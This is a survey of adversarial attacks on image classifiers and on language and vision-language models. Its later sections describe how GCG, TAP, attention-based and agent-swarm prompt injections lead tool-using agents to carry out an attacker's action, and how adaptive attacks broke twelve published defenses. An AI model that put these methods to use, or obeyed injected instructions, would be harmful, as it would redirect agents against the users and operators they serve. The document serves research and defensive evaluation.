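*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested most of them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and, in most cases, ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table gives the share of images mislabeled in some of the untargeted tests, averaged over each group of models.

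| Attack | ResNet-50, the substitute | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| DIM, with momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| MEF, which looks for flat regions | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS, which uses random operators and perturbations | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
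| MI-FGSM on all four convolutional networks | 99.4% | Also substitutes | 54.4% |

I-FGSM, a ten-step attack that is PGD without the random start, works far better than FGSM on the substitute but worse on every other group. Its extra steps follow details of the substitute's loss surface that other models don't share. This resembles overfitting in training, and most methods for improving transfer are ways to reduce it.

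*Momentum* keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the total:

m ← μ · m + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, then δ ← δ + α · sign(m),

where μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Directions that persist from step to step add up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. The persistent ones are more likely to reflect something both models respond to.

DIM resizes the image by a random amount and pads it before computing each gradient. A change that works only when every pixel is exactly in place stops working after this, and it probably wouldn't work on a different network either. Other attacks shift the image, shuffle its blocks or mix in a second picture, often averaging the gradient over several altered copies. EOT averages gradients in much the same way, but it copies the defense's own randomness, whereas a transfer attacker adds randomness as a substitute for the unknown model.

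Attacks that look for flat regions try to keep the loss high around the adversarial example as well as at it:

maximize over δ the smallest value of L(x + δ + n, y) for ‖n‖ ≤ r.

Suppose the substitute's loss reaches 10 at one point but drops to 2 a short distance away, while at another point it reaches 8 and stays above 7 nearby. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, the lower but broader peak is the safer choice for the attacker. MEF approximates a search for such peaks and had the best average result among the attacks that modify only the gradient calculation.

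An *ensemble* attack averages the loss over several substitutes, because a perturbation that works against several networks is more likely to work against another. Using four convolutional substitutes instead of one raised MI-FGSM's success rate on transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%.

The benchmark's results on defended models need more careful interpretation because the success rate counts every wrong label, whatever caused it. On an adversarially trained network, even I-FGSM reached 39.7%, and MEF reached only 47.6%. Most of the images counted as successes are probably ones the network would misclassify without an attack.

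### Why a chosen label transfers less often

An untargeted attack only requires the two models to have similar boundaries around the correct class in order to transfer. A targeted attack also requires the same class to lie beyond that boundary in both models, and ImageNet has 999 candidates. The four-substitute ensemble fooled transformers on 54.4% of images in untargeted attacks, but produced the chosen class on 0.6% in targeted ones. The success rate of BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, fell from 77.1% to 30.1%. The targeted attacks used 300 steps per image, and the untargeted ones used ten.

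The usual loss adds to the problem because its gradient shrinks as the substitute's confidence in the chosen class rises, so the attack stalls before other models also assign the image to that class. One remedy is to maximize the logit of the chosen class directly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mixing the adversarial image's features with those of ordinary images inside the substitute worked better. This mixing makes it harder for the attack to rely on quirks of that network.

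### Unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that many published improvements disappear when attacks are compared under equal conditions. VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients around the current image, had an average success rate of 52.7% in their tests. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached only 36.3% and 39.9%. Researchers had often left out strong earlier attacks of the same kind or compared input transformations only with plain gradient methods, which they easily outperform.

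They also recommend that researchers save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, use current pretrained weights for the target models (newer versions are more robust), and report how much computation an attack takes. Their own benchmark accounts poorly for computation because it fixes the number of steps, so an attack that computes twenty gradients per step is compared directly with one that computes one per step.

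Some of their conclusions don't match their tables. They write that ensembles with adaptive weights outperform simple averaging, but of the four methods they cite, three had a lower average than the simple ensemble and the fourth was 0.3 points higher. They name Everywhere Attack as the best targeted input transformation, but L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beat it on all eight undefended models. The overall averages also include the substitutes, which inflates every score, especially for ensembles, where four of the thirteen models are substitutes.

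### Non-robust features

The methods above exploit similarities between models but don't explain why independently trained networks are similar. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the similarity comes from the data. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, the paper calls a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] is positive. The feature is *robustly useful* if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Training rewards any useful feature, including patterns people can't see, and two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones.

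To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They then labeled the image with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabeled, with pictures of dogs labeled "ship" or "truck". A new network trained only on this set still had 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labeled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data.

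A stricter version of the experiment gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. Test accuracy was 43.7%, so the invisible changes must have carried information that is also present in normal images.

Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations in the random version might leak some robust features of the new class, and found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. The stricter version largely answers this objection, because its visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between models and from which a network can't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this means adversarial examples can have other causes.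 They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since examples that don't use shared features shouldn't transfer.

Both objections appeared in a discussion in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially skeptical groups could not refute the argument, and they replicated and extended the findings.

The experiment shows convincingly that non-robust features exist and are useful. The evidence that they cause transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabeled images made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. The theory predicts this pattern, but five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could also produce it.

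### Interference between features

A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if few of them are active at once, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal inputs, but an attacker can make many small effects add up. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 80 others, raising all 80 by 0.1 raises that feature by 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4. The argument has the same form as the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, but applies to features instead of pixels.

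In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested how superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

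For real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activations into distinct features, and found that these reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, adversarial training may discard detail, which would also make activations easier to reconstruct.

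*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links interference to the transfer of attacks between models. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so models trained on similar data should develop similar overlaps and share the same weaknesses. The paper describes superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This account is compatible with non-robust features, but Ilyas and colleagues hold that an adversarial change contains real patterns in the data, while Gorton and Lewis hold that it is a mixture of unrelated features that happen to overlap with the one under attack.

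### Queries guided by a substitute

An attacker who has a substitute and can also query the target can use the substitute's gradient as a first guess and correct it with queries. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's. If the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.3, an NES attacker without a substitute would need about 600 queries to estimate the target's gradient equally well for a 32-by-32 color image. An attacker with the substitute can instead test its gradient direction with two queries, one a step forward along it and one a step backward, and use the remaining queries where that direction fails.

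This help depends on how similar the models are, as MCGAttack's much weaker results against the Swin transformer suggest.

### What Contract And Conquer guarantees

None of these attacks comes with a proof that it will succeed. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) give such a proof for an attack that trains a substitute around a single image. In their main experiments, the attacker labels about 300 images close to the original by querying the target and trains a small ResNet-18 on them. The attacker then runs MI-FGSM on the substitute within an L∞ radius of ε = 0.125 around the original and sends the result to the target. If the two models label it differently, the attacker adds the image to the training set with the target's label, retrains the substitute and searches a smaller region around the failed attempt. The new radius is 0.99 times the distance between the last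 two attempts.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Every new substitute gives all stored images the target's labels, and the top score leads the next one by more than 2m.
- Moving an image by an L∞ distance d never changes any of the substitute's scores by more than G · d.
- In every round, the white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the substitute within the current region.

After j rounds, successive attempts are at most 0.99^(j−1) · ε apart. Once this distance is below m/G, each score changes by less than m between the two, so the substitute gives both the same label. By assumption, the substitute mislabels the latest attempt, so it also mislabels the previous one. The previous attempt is in the training set, where the substitute agrees with the target, so the target mislabels it too.

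The guarantee depends mostly on the last assumption. If the target has no adversarial example within the radius, it labels every stored image correctly. The substitute learns those labels, and once the region is small enough, the substitute can't have an adversarial example there either. The attack on the substitute then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. In effect, the proof shows that the method either fools the target or reaches a round in which it can't fool its own substitute. Chistyakova and Pautov list removing this assumption as future work.

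The proof can also require more rounds than the attacker has queries left. If m were 0.1 and G were 10, it would require about 250 rounds, but an attacker with 500 queries who spends 300 on the starting set has only 200 left. Chistyakova and Pautov don't report values for m or G.

In practice, the attack needed few queries. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 that returned only labels, it succeeded on all 100 test images with an average of only 488 queries and an average L∞ change of 0.153. GeoDA, the closest competitor on average change, averaged 0.180. Both changes are large, at 39 and 46 steps out of 255, and 0.153 exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125. If the stated settings are right, many of the successes lie outside the region the proof covers. The query count also excludes the work of training a new substitute in every round.

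### Recovering the parameters

A substitute model imitates the target's behavior, whereas *model extraction* in the strict sense recovers the target's parameters. The attacker can then run any white-box attack on the recovered model, and the resulting adversarial examples will work equally well on the target.

An attacker can easily recover the parameters of a linear classifier that returns its score s(x) = w·x + b. The score of an entirely black image is b, and the score of an image that is black except for a single value set to 1 is b plus that value's weight. Recovering all the parameters of the 3,072-input classifier from the earlier examples therefore takes 3,073 queries. Rounding the scores to three decimals hardly helps, because it shifts each estimated weight by at most 0.001 and the weights are ±0.02. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can find points on the boundary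 by binary search and recover w and b up to a common positive factor. This is enough for FGSM, which uses only the signs of the weights.

Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly. Many are linear within regions of the input space, and the slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker with very precise scores can locate these changes, use them to work out the first layer's weights, and then continue with the next layer. Researchers have recovered small networks almost exactly this way, but the method gets far more difficult with deeper networks and coarser outputs. For a large image classifier behind an ordinary interface, an attacker could usually make only an approximate copy.

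## Language and vision-language models

The input to a language model is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can't change a token by a small amount, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. FGSM and PGD therefore can't be applied directly to text.

### What a gradient reveals about tokens

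The first thing a language model does is replace each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Looking up a row in a table has no derivative. But as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, the lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and that multiplication does have one. Write E_v for the embedding of token v, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. Replacing the current token a with v then changes the loss by about

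(E_v − E_a) · g.

One backward pass gives g for every position, which is enough to estimate the change in loss for every possible replacement. This is the same straight-line approximation that FGSM uses, but the attacker can't keep the step small. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the current token is at 0, and the attacker wants to lower the loss, which is (w − 1)² at w. The slope at 0 is −2, so the estimated changes for candidate tokens at 1 and 4 are −2 and −8. The token at 4 looks far better, but the true changes are −1 and +8, so choosing it would raise the loss.

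The best-known gradient attack on text, *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), which Andy Zou and co-authors introduced in 2023, therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The attacker chooses an output y and minimizes

L = −Σ_j log P(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}),

where x is the whole input and y_j is the j-th token of y. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient and list the most promising replacements at each position the attacker controls.
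2. Draw a few hundred single replacements at random from these lists.
3. Compute the true loss for each one and keep the best.

With 25 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2.5 million possible single-token replacements and 10¹²⁵ possible texts. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG took 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations, to optimize 20 tokens. The gradient doesn't have to be exact, because the true loss decides every replacement. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes little compute.

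### What replaces the norm

An attack on a text classifier must usually preserve the text's meaning, so that the correct label stays the same. A person or another model has to judge whether the meaning is the same, because the number of changed words is not a reliable guide. Deleting "not" from a film review changes one word but reverses the correct label, while a complete rewrite may leave the label unchanged.

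Most recent attacks on language models don't target a classifier. In a *jailbreak*, users try to get a model to produce content that its developer has prohibited. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page. The third party is limited mainly by where they can write. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, point out that text has no natural limit comparable to the norms used for images, because models accept very long inputs and a longer injection may go unnoticed. When they allowed the attacker 35 tokens instead of 20, success rates generally rose.

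### Images bring back the small step

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. An image encoder turns each image into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the text. Every operation between the pixels and the output has a gradient, so PGD again works on images.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open model, with a picture of a red traffic light and a question about whether to stop or go. The attacker knew the model's parameters and used the difference between the logits of the two answers as the loss, much like the Carlini–Wagner margin. After 4 steps, "stop" still had the higher logit, 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" was ahead by 13.3 to 9.1 after 8 steps and by 13.7 to 5.6 after 20. The attacker could also target any other word in the vocabulary, including answers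 the application's designers had never considered. An attack confined to a patch of the image was so brittle that NVIDIA thought it unlikely to work as a printed sticker.

Against a closed model, the attacker can use open image encoders as substitutes. The attacker picks a target picture and changes the original until the encoders produce similar vectors for both:

maximize Σ_m cos( f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_target) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

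where f_m is the m-th encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. The closed model then describes the altered image, and the attack succeeds if another language model judges that the description matches the target picture.

In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported that such an attack, called M-Attack, had success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Two groups have since tested M-Attack on newer models alongside their own attacks: Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Both groups used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

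| Closed model | M-Attack (2025) | Group's own attack | Image pairs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
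| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |

The old attack is now much less effective against most of these models, but better attacks have recovered a good part of that lost effectiveness. The two groups used different target pictures and judges, so their rows aren't comparable. Every attack Zhao and colleagues tried was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

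Jia and colleagues chose their attack's settings by testing them on 100 image pairs against six closed models, including the three in the table, so these results benefited from some feedback from the targets. Five newer models are a cleaner test because they played no part in that choice. On those five, the attack succeeded on 66.7% of images on average, from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the original six models, the same attack averaged 75.0% with 1,000 pairs and 85.5% with 100, so a figure based on 100 pairs could easily be off by ten points.

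Simple image cleaning is only a partial defense. In the 100-pair test, the attacker hadn't adapted to any of the six cleaning methods. JPEG compression lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best method, a learned purifier, lowered it to 58.7%.

Transfer works less well on closed models than on open ones. Jia and colleagues averaged 86.3% on six open models, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difference to closed models being less similar to the substitutes. But open models vary widely too. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget. The paper calls the model highly robust, but Athalye and colleagues list a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget as a warning sign of a failing attack.

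### Whether gradients still help on text

Internal access can't hurt an attacker, but on text the gradients may add little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with a query attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, one language model proposes injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best candidates. The targets were agents with tools for tasks such as email and banking. An attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

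| Attack | Access | Injection optimized for one task | Injection optimized for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Parameters | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 proposing | Queries | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini proposing | Queries | 36.6% | 10.7% |

With GPT-5 proposing the injections, the query attack (TAP) did almost twice as well as the gradient attack (GCG) and took less than half the computing time per task. But in the last column, GCG did better than TAP when the weaker GPT-5-mini proposed TAP's injections. Much of TAP's advantage therefore comes from the capability of the attacking model, and GCG doesn't use one.

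In a more direct test, Hofer and colleagues filled GCG's shortlist at random and kept everything else the same. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Pandya and colleagues found in a similar comparison that the average loss fell at almost the same rate with and without gradients. Both results suggest that the gradient estimate is too crude over the distance between two tokens to be of much use.

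Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* cites Hofer and colleagues as showing that optimization-based attacks are less effective on larger and more recent models, but their experiments don't quite establish this. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient-based attack, directly on only two models, each with 4 billion parameters, and tested larger and newer ones by transfer. Injections made on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that such injections rarely transfer to another developer's models, but how well GCG would work with GPT-5's own gradients is unknown. TAP, which could query GPT-5, succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs.

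The strongest evidence that internal access helps attackers comes from an attack on *attention* weights, which determine how much each token influences a language model's processing of the others. Pandya and colleagues used gradients to find tokens that shift attention toward the injected instructions, whereas GCG looks for tokens that make a chosen output more likely. They tested the attack on models with SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions inside data and that had stopped nearly all GCG attacks. The new attack succeeded 75% of the time on a Mistral model and 57% on a Llama 3 model. GCG's failure against SecAlign was therefore due more to its loss function than to the strength of the defense.

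### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Defenses for language models have largely followed the pattern of image defenses, with strong initial results that later attacks overturned. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to hold attack success rates near zero. They chose among four kinds of attack (gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers), using those they expected to work best on each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

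| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

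These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. Gradient attacks played a small part. On RPO, they reached 96% and reinforcement learning reached 98%, but Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack.

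Tests of the MELON defense provide a rare measurement of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design and code. This knowledge tells the attacker which check the injection has to pass, and doesn't involve gradients.

None of the automated attacks is as dependable as PGD is for images. On a shared subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the 500-plus entrants in a competition collectively broke all of them. This compares one algorithm with many people's combined efforts, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 14 of 37 attack papers use optimization, but researchers still test defenses mainly on fixed templates.

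### Budget, skill and visible reasoning

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues measured how several attacker resources affect success in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). They built 100 scenarios in which a model works on a user's task with tools, and the attacker can write into the last tool result. The attacker's goal was a harmless but unrelated tool call with specified arguments. With a harmless goal, a model can't pass just by recognizing something dangerous, so the test measures whether it follows the wrong instructions. Eight teams of two AI agents searched for an injection and shared notes, with up to 20 evaluations per agent, or 320 per scenario. The researchers switched off all defenses outside the models.

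The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | After 150 evaluations | At full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

For Gemini 4 Argon, roughly doubling the budget raised the number of successful attacks from 13 to 34.

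The attacker's ability mattered even more. None of the three Flash attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 evaluations. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that resistance falls as attackers become more capable, but most of the drop comes from one attacker, Argon. Averaged over all seven targets, resistance was 42.1%, 42.1% and 38.7% against the three Flash attackers, and 23.1% against Argon.

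With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, showing it the target's written reasoning cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's own resistance after 150 evaluations from 73% to 61%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 100% to 92%. The other two targets lost only two points each, well within chance for 100 scenarios. Replacing the attacker with Argon, while keeping the reasoning hidden, cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 34%, about three times the drop from showing the reasoning.

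One smaller test left the external defenses on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, a version of the method broke Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) from an older benchmark. Without those defenses, the same attacker broke the same model in about 89% of the new scenarios, but it had six times as many queries and the tasks were different, so the difference doesn't show how much the defenses helped.

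## How much internal knowledge is worth against deployed systems

Most attack results can't be compared across levels of access, because the target model, budget and goal differ as well as the attacker's knowledge. Mądry and colleagues made a rare controlled comparison on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They ran seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and varied only the model that supplied the gradients.

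| Model that supplied the gradients | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 87.3% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Same architecture, separate adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |

The attack using the first substitute lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell another 21.8 points when the substitute had the same defense as the target, and a further 14.2 when the attack used the target's own parameters. On this network, knowing about the defense helped the attack more than having the parameters did. This result comes from one network and one attack from 2017, but knowledge of the defense also helped the attackers of MELON.

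### Sorting what attackers know

Most of the literature counts both substitutes in this table as black-box attacks, although the attacker had the target's architecture and training data. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) describe an attacker's information more exactly by dividing it into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defense. Within a category, one kind of information ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Parameters therefore rank above scores, and scores above labels, as is usual, while knowledge of the architecture ranks neither above nor below the ability to query.

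They collected 83 papers on attacks from 2022 onward, chose 20 of them and compared the published results. The table shows the share of images that models mislabeled in untargeted attacks.

| What the attacker used | ImageNet, undefended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, with the target's training data and details of its training | 19–93% | 93% | 43% |
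| Labels only | 99% | – | – |
| Scores | 99% | 100% | – |
| Parameters | 97–100% | 100% | 21–42% |

Information about the model helped most. Attackers who could query an undefended model did about as well as those with its parameters, and needed no other information. The training data and method mattered much more for attackers who could not query the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be less difficult than researchers had supposed, since the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 came within 7.3 points of the best white-box attack. But an attacker who has the developer's training data and knows the training method is hardly an outsider. Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that papers on transfer attacks usually assume this knowledge without stating it.

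The paper's evidence that training data is important is weaker. A transfer attack that used unrelated data succeeded on only 47% of CIFAR-10 images, but it targeted a custom model, and the paper elsewhere calls this result unreliable.

The last column shows similar figures for transfer and white-box attacks on defended models, but the attacks had different targets. (The paper reports a transfer average of 47.52%, although its five results average 42.5%.) Four of the five targets in the transfer test used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks computed on other models. The fifth was the network by Mądry and colleagues, where the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The two stronger white-box attacks raised the average error rate of a dozen RobustBench models from 12.5% to about 42%. Access to parameters therefore still seems to help a great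 deal against a well-defended model.

The quality of the attack matters too. Two white-box attacks on the same defended network produced error rates of 21% and 47%. A comparison of published results therefore partly measures how well each attack used the information it had.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reran black-box attacks with the same resources for every attacker. An earlier paper had reported that its attack, ODS-RGF, needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, but only ODS-RGF had used substitute models, four in all. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in the simplest way they could. They first tried transferring an adversarial example from the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on the images where this failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the attack succeeded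 on every image.

Comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, as is usual, can also mislead, because some attacks take longer per step. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps each, but its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both had the same running time. Running MIDI-FGSM for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM.

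Attackers who can't query the target also can't tell when to stop modifying an image. In one targeted test, the attack fooled the substitute models on nearly all images almost at once, while success on the target kept rising for roughly ten minutes of running time. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, though the loss on the substitutes kept increasing. The attacker therefore couldn't use success or loss on the substitutes to choose which version of the image to send. A few queries could help a transfer attacker a lot, just by letting them check progress on the target.

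Suya and colleagues also found that commercial services typically return scores for the top few classes, but only one of the 164 attacks in the survey was designed for that case. When the researchers adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, it beat that earlier attack but mostly lost to an attack that used only the label. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, so this result reflects how little work has gone into attacks that use partial scores. Complete scores do help. In targeted tests with 10,000 queries per image, attacks with full scores succeeded on nearly all images, while the best label-only attack succeeded on 20%.

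### Whether transfer and query attacks need different defenses

A developer who keeps the parameters secret still has to deal with both transfer and query attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step, affects the two attacks in opposite ways. With a low rate, training tends to settle on a solution whose loss changes more abruptly as the input changes. Smaller input changes can then fool the model, which helps a query attacker. But the model's gradients also line up less well with those of typical substitute models, which hinders a transfer attacker. The median cosine similarity between the two gradients fell from about 0.25 to nearly 0 as the learning rate dropped.

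The table shows the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitutes, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

| Training | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Four settings tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
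| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The conflict is real if the developer changes only the learning rate. It is much less serious in general, because a search over four settings found a combination that beat both of the first two rows under both attacks. Adversarial training did far better than that combination, so the two kinds of attack don't require different defenses. The argument for tuning is that it takes less compute. Adversarial training could take up to 40 GPU hours per model, while the tuned models needed fewer rounds of training than usual.

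The tuned model's protection may also be fragile. All ten substitutes used the default settings, and an attacker who knew about the tuning could train substitutes with the same settings. The limit of 500 queries is low, and accuracy would probably fall further with more. On ImageNet, the lowest learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%, a trade-off few developers would accept.

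### What happens to an image before the model receives it

In most experiments, the model receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A deployed service may first resize, crop or compress the image, and may combine the model's output with other checks. The attacker often doesn't know which of these steps the service uses or in what order.

Suppose a service shrinks images by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel by 8 steps, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the averaged pixel typically changes by 2 steps. If all 16 pixels in a block change in the same direction, the averaged pixel changes by the full 8 steps. Coarse patterns therefore survive this kind of processing better than fine ones, but they can also be easier to see.

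In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues measured this conflict for four attacks that use confidence scores. They tested whether adversarial examples survived JPEG compression, whether a detector could recognize them and whether people noticed the changes. One of the attacks was their own, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates to produce smoother changes and uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the image to alter. They ran the target model, a ResNet152V2, themselves, and every attack tried to make it label a cat as a dog.

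| Attack | Survived compression | Detector score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |

Square Attack, among the most query-efficient attacks in earlier tests, was the easiest to detect and the most visible. No attack did well on all three tests. Panebianco and colleagues write that ECLIPSE remained successful after compression in 89% of cases, counting every image whose confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. Under their stricter limit of 0.05, only 18.7% of images passed. The attacks could have done better if they had included compression in the search, as an adaptive attacker would.

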